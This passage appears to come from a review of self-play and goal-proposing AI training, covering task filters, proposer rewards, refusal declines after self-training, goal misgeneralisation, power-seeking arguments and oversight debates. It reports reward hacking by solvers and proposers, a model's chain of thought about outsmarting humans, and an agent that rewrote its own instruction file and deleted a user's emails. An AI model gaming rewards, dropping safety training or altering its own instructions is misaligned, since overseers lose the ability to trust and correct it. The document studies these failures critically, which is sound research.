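With the filter on, even a solver graded only on agreement learned nearly as well as one graded against real outputs. Every Python run collapsed when the filter was off. The solvers graded on agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, because that earns the full reward. The solvers graded against real outputs learned nothing from those outputs, because their training set filled with programs whose output depends on chance or on how Python displays a number.

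Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without the filter. Their results in the tiny language qualify this, because its programs can't be ambiguous and solvers graded against real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter, though they didn't clearly improve. Each task seems to need one definite answer, which either a filter or the language itself can ensure.

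They also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. In Python, when the solver was graded on agreement and the filter was off, the run collapsed faster if the proposer had access to real outputs. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner tasks, which make it easiest for the solver to settle into giving the same answer every time. In the tiny language, however, the run whose proposer had access to real outputs ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

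It is hard to notice when the filter lets through a small share of the invalid tasks. At 5%, agreement and correctness began to diverge in training, but test accuracy only fell from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several kinds of test still looked normal at 40%, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

### Difficult tasks that teach little

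A valid task can still be useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* examines what happens over a long run when the proposer's reward depends only on the solver's success rate. The tasks are theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The aim was for a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible.

The method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts three roles from the same model. For each unproved target, the *Conjecturer* (the proposer) writes a simpler, related theorem, and the *Solver* makes eight attempts at each. The *Guide* then scores the new theorem for how closely it relates to the target and how cleanly it is stated. The Conjecturer's reward is

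(1 − solve rate) × Guide's score,

and it is 0 if the Solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch.

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer eventually wrote long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. The Solver could prove many of these theorems, so it had more to train on, but it proved fewer targets.

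The Guide had a modest effect on the final result. Curves fitted to the results level off at 67.1% of targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and these estimates can shift by about 1.1 points depending on which data are fitted. Showing the Conjecturer an unproved target seems to have mattered more. With neither targets nor Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-play with an untrained Conjecturer did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. It did worse than either trained version that saw the targets, because the Solver soon learned to solve everything the untrained Conjecturer could write.

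The Solver can also cause the Conjecturer to fail. One common training algorithm made the Solver's proofs nearly identical from one attempt to the next, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The Conjecturer receives no reward in either case, so it had almost no signal to learn from.

With the full method, the small model eventually proved more of the target theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the small one had trained on them and used about 1,900 generations per target. The result shows that self-play can make good use of a lot of computing, but it does not compare the two models' general ability.

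The Guide's standards also came from people. The researchers did a long trial run, looked for flaws in the theorems, and rewrote the Guide's instructions so that it would give theorems with those flaws lower scores. They kept the Guide fixed during the main run, but they expect harder problems to need a Guide that learns.

### Anchoring tasks to real problems

Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, based the proposer's tasks on 146 real programming problems, called "goalposts". They selected these from a set of 601 by removing every problem that any of several trained models could solve in 100 attempts. The proposer sees a goalpost and writes an easier version, the *lemma*, which the system keeps if the solver succeeds 30% to 70% of the time. The proposer then writes a harder version of the lemma, the *lift*, without seeing the goalpost again. The system keeps the lift if the solver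 succeeds 10% to 50% of the time. It also rejects any new task that is almost the same as an earlier one.

All results in the table come from the same 7-billion-parameter code model, tested on 216 later problems. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds.

| Training | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5% | 31.2% |
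| GASP | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| Real problems only | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| GASP and real problems | 19.9% | 34.5% |

GASP scores only slightly higher than Absolute Zero, and the comparison is between three GASP runs and one published Absolute Zero model. Both groups also chose their best checkpoints using scores that included these tests. GASP did about as well as training on the real problems, and combining the two worked best.

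GASP also solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at some point in training, counting all three runs and allowing 100 attempts each time. A problem solved at one checkpoint was often unsolved at the next. Chance can inflate this kind of count. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time, and the second time it solved 7 of the 25 problems it had failed completely the first time. Luck is a less likely explanation for GASP's solutions, because its goalposts had remained unsolved through far more testing and a model trained directly on them solved none. The count still probably overstates how many problems the model can solve dependably.

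The tasks did not always lead towards their goalposts. One goalpost was to find how far a man in iron armour can walk across a grid where any magnet next to him stops him from moving further. The lemma was to find the largest open area in a maze, which keeps the idea of connected squares but drops the magnets. The lift added diagonal moves and more complicated walls, which made the task harder but no closer to the original. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that language models often make a task harder by adding constraints, and that their system doesn't check whether a task helps with its goalpost.

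### Rewarding the direction of learning

*CompassPlay* measures a task's usefulness more directly. Whenever a model trains on a problem, its weights shift slightly, and the *gradient* describes the direction of that shift. CompassPlay computes one gradient for the proposed task and another for a set of reference problems that represent what people want the model to learn. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

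reward = (g_task · g_ref) ÷ (‖g_task‖ × ‖g_ref‖).

The reward is 1 if training on the task would push the weights in exactly the same direction as training on the reference problems, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Two tasks with the same solve rate can therefore earn different rewards. The reward applies only to tasks that the solver gets right some of the time.

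The coding experiments used 32 mathematics problems as the reference. The proposer never saw these problems, and the solver practised only on code. Averaged over three runs, CompassPlay scored 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, 1.5 and 2.7 points higher than with Absolute Zero's reward. The mathematics scores varied a lot between runs. Computing the gradients made each training step about a third longer. With equal computing time, the lead shrank to about 1 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

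A more direct way to measure usefulness is to train a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and see whether it improves. The CompassPlay team reconstructed an earlier method that does this, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95.

The new reward could also be exploited. The Lean experiments had no separate set of reference problems. Instead, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that proof. Repeating the theorem under new names gave an almost perfect match, so the proposer learned to copy. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how different the wording was reduced that share to below 0.5%.

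With that correction, CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as training with a difficulty reward did in 150, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. After 150 rounds each, the totals were close, at 2,031 for CompassPlay and 2,010 for the difficulty reward, and each method was run only once. CompassPlay's objective is closer to the designers' purpose than a solve rate is, but the proposer still learned to score well without writing anything new.

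### The "uh-oh moment"

While training Llama-3.1-8B with Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw worrying chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before its answer). In the example they publish, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight, even if people no longer write the tasks.

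One output shows that the trained model can produce such a sentence, but not that it had a lasting aim of that kind or would act on one. Zhao and colleagues mention several instances but don't say how often they occurred, or whether the same model wrote such things before training or after training on human-written problems. The talk of outsmarting machines and people could also come from the training task, since half of the training rewards the model for writing puzzles that it usually fails to solve.

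### Refusals before and after training

Tests on many prompts, before and after training, are better evidence. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared four Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from, measuring how often each responded safely to standard sets of harmful requests. All four became less safe. The two code models were also less likely to refuse requests for harmful programs. In separate 200-step training runs, tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

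Shao and colleagues report that safety fell even when the self-written training data contained nothing openly unsafe. They found a similar decline in SEAgent, a program that operates a computer and builds its own series of harder tasks from its recent failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

The Absolute Zero models in these tests had started as base models, which have had little or no training to refuse harmful requests. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) began with instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, which refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. It trained them for 500 steps with Absolute Zero or with EVOL-RL, another self-training method. The refusal rate fell to between 70% and 75%, mostly in the first 200 steps. The pattern was the same for both methods and all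 three families, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

Measurement error can't easily explain a fall of that size, but it can produce smaller ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a test with 10 harmful prompts seemed to show that self-training had cut refusals by 10 points, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeats of the larger test gave falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, so Xu and colleagues say only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points. Their training was also much lighter, adjusting only a small set of added weights over about 270 steps, and the model did not write its own problems.

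A before-and-after comparison can't show whether a model became less safe because it wrote its own tasks, since any further training might have the same effect. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models can reason their way out of their safety training after harmless training on mathematics or code. Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent whose weights never changed. It worked through an existing set of software problems and kept notes on what had succeeded. With access to those notes, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Neither case involved self-written tasks, so a system can become less safe without them. A direct test would train the same model for equally long on self-written and human-written tasks of the same kind and difficulty, then compare refusals.

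Shao and colleagues partly reversed this loss of safety in one Absolute Zero model by giving it a short round of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-play.

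## What goal-setting systems show about the safety of self-generated objectives

Most arguments about AI systems that choose their own objectives concern future systems. But goal-proposing systems already literally choose objectives, and their designers have published the rules for choosing them. We can therefore check some common claims against working examples, although the examples are small.

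### Choosing goals without choosing values

When OpenAI's goal-setting agent, Alice, built a tower of blocks, it set a goal that no person had specified. But people had defined a goal as an arrangement of objects, decided how closely the other agent, Bob, had to match it, and given Alice 5 extra points if Bob failed. Alice's choice of goals depended on those decisions and on which goals were hard for Bob to match. If a system's values are the standards by which it prefers one goal to another, then people chose Alice's values.

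This is harder to argue when goals are written in open-ended language or code. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact representation of the target paired with a function that measures progress towards it. Alice supplied only the target and people supplied the function, but a language model can write both.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. Its goals are reward functions, short Python programs that turn each step of a simulation into a number. One generation goes like this:

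1. A new policy trains on each new reward function.
2. The program tests every policy under every reward function in the population.
3. A reward function survives if its own policy scores highest on it and also beats random behaviour.
4. A language model called the Planner looks at the survivors and at how varied their behaviour is. It picks up to three of them as parents for each new reward function and describes in words what the new one should bring about.
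5. A second language model, the Mutator, writes the code.

| Part | OpenAI's robot arm | Habitats |
|---|---|---|
| Goal space | Arrangements of objects on a table | Any reward program that runs in the simulation |
| Success test | A fixed tolerance for position and angle | The reward program itself |
| Proposer | Alice, a trained policy | Two prompted language models |
| What favours one goal over another | Points for goals that Bob fails | The prompts, the models' own tendencies and the survival rule |
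| Solver | Bob, one policy for all goals | A separate policy for each reward program |

Goal-setting systems can generate objectives that nobody specified. For a simulated running robot, the Planner proposed a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop", and the resulting policy learned to run backwards. In a card environment with no built-in task, the first reward programs required cards in ascending order, and later ones combined spatial patterns with prime numbers and divisibility.

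People still fixed the simulated worlds, the possible actions, the learning algorithm and the survival rule. But the survival rule only tests whether a policy can learn the reward and whether another policy does better on it. In principle, it would keep a reward for slamming the robot into the ground as readily as one for running, so the tendency towards gallops and prime numbers must come largely from the language models. When Bolouri and colleagues changed only the language model in the card environment, the strongest of three Gemini models produced behaviour 62% more diverse than one of the others did and 110% more diverse than the third did. The comparison is rough, because each run's diversity is measured against its own rewards, but a gap that large suggests that the model matters a great deal.

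So the claim that people choose the values holds for such systems only in a weaker form, because people choose the standards mainly by choosing a language model, and nobody has written those standards down. Many agents fall between Alice and Habitats, including two described in *Is this machine playing?* (2026). Voyager explores Minecraft by following a curriculum that a language model produces from a prompt. The agents in Project Sid generate local goals within the personality traits and community objectives they are given.

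The claim fails if a system can rewrite the parts that people meant to keep fixed. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), cites a report about OpenClaw, a program that runs language-model agents on a user's computer. One agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how the agent should behave, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Alice, by contrast, could not have changed the rule that awarded her points through anything she did with the robot arm. The OpenClaw case is a single second-hand report, and it doesn't show that the agent had any lasting purpose.

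### Objectives that take no account of harm

A proposer can supply useless or harmful goals even when it works as designed. The block-stacking proposer followed its objective when it began choosing goals off the table, since those places were new. AMIGo's teacher also followed its objective when it received no share of the task reward, but the student could not solve the harder tasks.

The same gap appears in a general definition of open-ended systems. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a series of things, such as designs, theorems or policies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting item T after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both

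- *novel*: for every *t* and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T); and
- *learnable*: for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In other words, there is always something more surprising to come, and studying past items always helps. Random noise on a television screen fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned its statistics has nothing more to learn. A series of ever more unusual poisons could meet both. Hughes and colleagues recognise this, and warn of discoveries with harmful uses and of systems that get lost in obscure theorems or useless proteins.

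Ordinary rewards have the same fault. A reward for cleaning the floor quickly includes no penalty for breaking a vase in the way. But an engineer with one goal in mind can look for the damage it might cause. A proposer is meant to find goals that nobody has listed, so nobody can inspect them all in advance. Inspecting the early ones is not enough because, as Sheth and colleagues point out, a system can pass a safety check on what it produces now and fail on what it produces later. AMIGo's teacher began with nearby tiles and moved on to locked doors, so a check of its first thousand goals would have covered mostly the nearby tiles.

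Sheth and colleagues go further and argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, partly because they have no fixed objective. Unpredictability does follow from the definition of novelty, but surprising results need not be harmful. And most goal-proposing systems do have a fixed objective. For example, a designer could use Skew-Fit's objective to predict the many broken-cup goals described earlier. Such predictions cover the kinds of goals to expect, though not each goal, and are most useful when the goal space is small enough for people to think through its contents.

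Language models may also help filter out bad goals. Hughes and colleagues expect them to guide exploration towards what people find interesting, as OMNI does. Sheth and colleagues reply that using a model to judge what is interesting may guide exploration poorly, and may favour results that are new but misleading.

### What remains when the proposer is gone

In the original self-play game, Alice and Bob are networks with separate weights, and only Bob acts in the target task. After training, the designers can delete Alice, and Bob's tasks must then come from outside the system.

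Bob keeps his skills after the proposer is deleted, however, including any he learned from goals that nobody wanted. A robot that had practised breaking cups, for example, would still be able to break them. Habitats provides some evidence of how well skills last without the process that set the goals. Bolouri and colleagues took 15 finished policies from the card environment, froze them, and trained a new policy to switch between them on ten tasks that people had fixed beforehand. After 10,000 episodes, the new policy won about 62% of comparisons with policies that had trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes on each task. The experiment tested useful skills, but the method doesn't prevent harmful ones from being reused in the same way.

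The proposer and solver are harder to separate in language models. In Absolute Zero, the model uses the same weights to write puzzles and solve them, so developers can't delete the proposer and can only stop prompting the model to write tasks. Even when the two are separate networks, a user can add a new proposer in a few lines of code, such as one that randomly picks old states as goals for the solver.

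If a solver waits for goals, a person has to supply one or connect the solver to something that will, and a developer can check goals at that point. An agent that keeps setting its own goals while in use has no such checkpoint unless its designers add one. A bad goal during training wastes practice or breaks a simulated cup, but the same goal in use may affect someone's files or home.

An agent that keeps learning may change after its safety tests. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports declines in safety whether agents modified their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Most of the evidence comes from text and code, but for SEAgent, the computer-using agent that builds its own tasks, the rate of unsafe completions on one benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey leaves open whether a self-evolving agent can stay safe when humans have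 no input into its goals, feedback, updates or actions. If it can't, agents with that much autonomy would become less safe however well people designed the first version.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Removing the proposer also does not change what the solver has learned to pursue, which may not be the intended goal. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

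Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, where it earned 10 points for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training. They argue that this kind of failure can be more dangerous than incompetence, which causes accidents, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

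Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice was wrong only if the designers wanted it to find lines.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze, where the agent learned to head for the corner that usually held the cheese and kept relying on location until the cheese appeared over quite a large area.

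Goal-proposing systems may have an advantage here, because they train the solver on varied goals. If the goals are spread across the maze, always going to one corner earns little reward, so the solver has to use the goal it receives. But a proposer that sets a narrow range of goals, like the Alice that mostly made its worm swim in one direction, could still let the solver rely on such a shortcut. This is an inference, since the agents in these experiments had one fixed reward and no goal as input.

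In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested whether having an adversary choose the training levels works better than choosing them at random. Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner misses at most 0.001 of reward per maze on average, so training may never correct it. If the cheese is elsewhere in most mazes after training, the same mouse fails in most of them.

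The adversary looks for levels with high *regret*:

regret = best possible average reward in the level − the policy's average reward in the level.

A mouse that has learned to go to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and close to 1 when it is elsewhere, so an adversary that maximizes regret picks the mazes that are rare in ordinary training, and keeps picking them until the mouse goes for the cheese. In the basic version of the theory, the policy can see the whole level. Some policy could therefore act optimally in every level, which makes the minimum worst-case regret 0. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum falls at most ε short of optimal on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training.

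The guarantee assumes an ideal adversary and nearly ideal training, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran experiments in three small grid worlds. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one from 0.001% to 10%. With randomly chosen levels, the agent learned the right goal only when this share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In the first world, where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the adversarial methods succeeded at 1%. Agents trained with the most advanced adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible reward, were robust at every share above zero.

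The weak point was measuring regret, because in practice nobody knows the best possible reward. The program instead uses the highest score the agent has achieved in each level. In a world with keys and chests, the revealing levels had few chests, so the agent was unlikely to score highly there by chance. The program therefore underestimated the regret in those levels, and one adversarial method did worse than random choice. The approach also needs a reliable reward for the right goal in unusual levels, and some way to train on those levels.

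Alice's original reward, Bob's time minus her own, was already a rough measure of regret, because her time showed how fast the task could be done. Filters for intermediate difficulty are less promising. When the cheese is not in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse almost always fails, so its chance of success *p* and the learnability score p(1 − p) are both near zero. Such a filter would therefore discard many of the mazes that the mouse most needs to train on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one had yet tested selection by learnability in this way.

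The regret result concerns a goal that people chose and wrote into the reward. If regret were measured against Alice's goals instead, training would teach Bob to pursue those goals faithfully, whether or not people wanted them.

### Control as a by-product

A solver trained to reach any goal it is given is rewarded for controlling its environment. Sukhbaatar and colleagues observed that both Alice and Bob benefit from more control, and connected this to *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Colas and colleagues likewise describe the motivation to master self-generated goals as being about control, whereas curiosity is about prediction.

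Skew-Fit's objective, for example, measures how closely the final state follows the goal. With three open rooms and one locked room, an agent that can't use the key scores at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If it learns to use the key, it can reach all four rooms on request and score 2 bits. The objective therefore rewards learning to use keys, although it has no term for them.

This is far from evidence of power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping influence beyond what the task requires. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that aims such as self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal an agent starts with, because they help with so many goals. A solver trained on thousands of goals might therefore learn such aims sooner than most agents.

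But the self-play experiments didn't test whether an agent tends to take control when its goal doesn't call for it. They rewarded the ability to control things when a goal required it, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured control only through the tasks that Alice set. The reward also discouraged Bob from gathering more control than he needed, because he lost reward for every step he took, including any spent fetching an unnecessary key. The key would have been useless in the next episode anyway, because each episode started afresh. Nobody in the maze could switch Bob off, so he had no occasion to prevent it.

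An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that an agent can keep gathering a resource after doing so stops helping. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed, the agent still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, even though this only delayed its reward. However, the agent had no proposer, and hoarding keys in a maze is not the same as seeking influence over people. A more direct test would compare how often solvers trained on many proposed goals and solvers trained on a single goal take resources that their current goal doesn't require.

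### What small worlds leave out

A simulator can undo almost any mistake by starting again. It usually contains no people to deceive or injure, no passwords to steal and nothing of value to lose. Episodes are short as well. Sheth and colleagues describe a reported incident in which an OpenClaw agent had an instruction to ask before acting, lost it when its working memory filled up, and began to delete the user's emails. The user could not stop it remotely. An agent in a grid world with a few hundred steps per episode has no such instruction to forget. (The OpenClaw agent was carrying out its task, not a goal of its own, so the incident is about long-running agents in general.)

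Small worlds also run out of new goals. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Even there, novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because the variety of tasks and the size of the network were limited. Bolouri and colleagues say they can't claim unlimited open-ended evolution because their environments are bounded. So these experiments can't show how a proposer would behave in a world where there is always something new to try.

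An unwanted goal in a small simulated world shows that such goals can arise, and often why. Finding none there is much weaker evidence that a deployed system would be safe. Unwanted goals may be more or less common in deployed agents, which face more hazards but may also have permissions, monitoring and safety training that a simulated ant lacks.

Goals that nobody specified can also arise without a proposer. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, discusses recent incidents in which AI agents cheated on their assigned tasks and "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified", including cyberattacks. A proposer's goals are explicit, so people can record and read them. We may therefore learn little from research on proposers about goals that an agent never states.

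### What different researchers conclude

Hughes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, favour building open-ended systems. They argue that a system can't keep producing new knowledge from a fixed set of data, and that a superhuman system will have to generate its own experience, for instance by setting its own goals. But they want safety work to proceed alongside development, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. They treat human understanding and guidance as minimum requirements, partly because a system is of little use if nobody can understand its discoveries.

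Sheth and colleagues want safety research to come before large-scale deployment. Their proposals include limits on how far each new result may depart from earlier ones, oversight that adapts as the system changes, and compulsory audits of sufficiently capable systems. They also say that speed, novelty and safety can't all be maximized at once. Their main example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. The example shows that growth outpaced security in one case, but not that the trade-off is unavoidable. They don't ask for broad limits on development, and they accept that open-ended methods can make other AI systems more robust by finding their weaknesses.

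Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take a stricter position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank agents by how much control people hand over, argue that risk rises with each level, and find no clear benefit at the top level. They review products, surveys, news and earlier research but run no experiments. Their top level consists of agents that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, which has little to do with setting goals. OpenAI's Alice, which sets goals but can't write code, would fall outside this level, while a coding agent that works only on users' requests could fall inside it. Their argument applies to self-set goals mainly where letting an agent set its own goals is another way of handing over control.

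Bengio and colleagues question whether advanced AI needs goals of its own. They propose a *Scientist AI* that explains observations and estimates probabilities without acting to bring about any outcome. They argue it could generate hypotheses and design experiments without human-like agency, which conflicts with the view that discovery requires a system to pursue its own problems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops this proposal into a formal safety argument and warns that training on downstream outcomes can produce goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. The argument covers only the predictor, which someone could still build into an agent, so *AI Safety* (2026) treats it as one safeguard among several, alongside controls on the whole system.

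A predictor can't replace the practice a robot needs to learn to stack blocks, but Bengio and colleagues' argument is about general-purpose agents. They list narrow knowledge, a limited range of actions and short planning horizons among the ways to reduce the risk from agents, and most goal-proposing robots and game players already have all three.

Children invent problems and judge for themselves whether they have solved them. The survey by Colas and colleagues presents the developmental view that machines must do the same to acquire an open-ended range of skills. This view is compatible with strict limits on where such a machine may act, because it is about what learning requires. In November 2026, Bolouri and colleagues set out such limits for Habitats. They warn that outside controlled simulations, automatically written objectives could produce unintended goals or reduce human oversight.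 For any real-world use, they call for sandboxing, restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to halt the system and reverse its changes.
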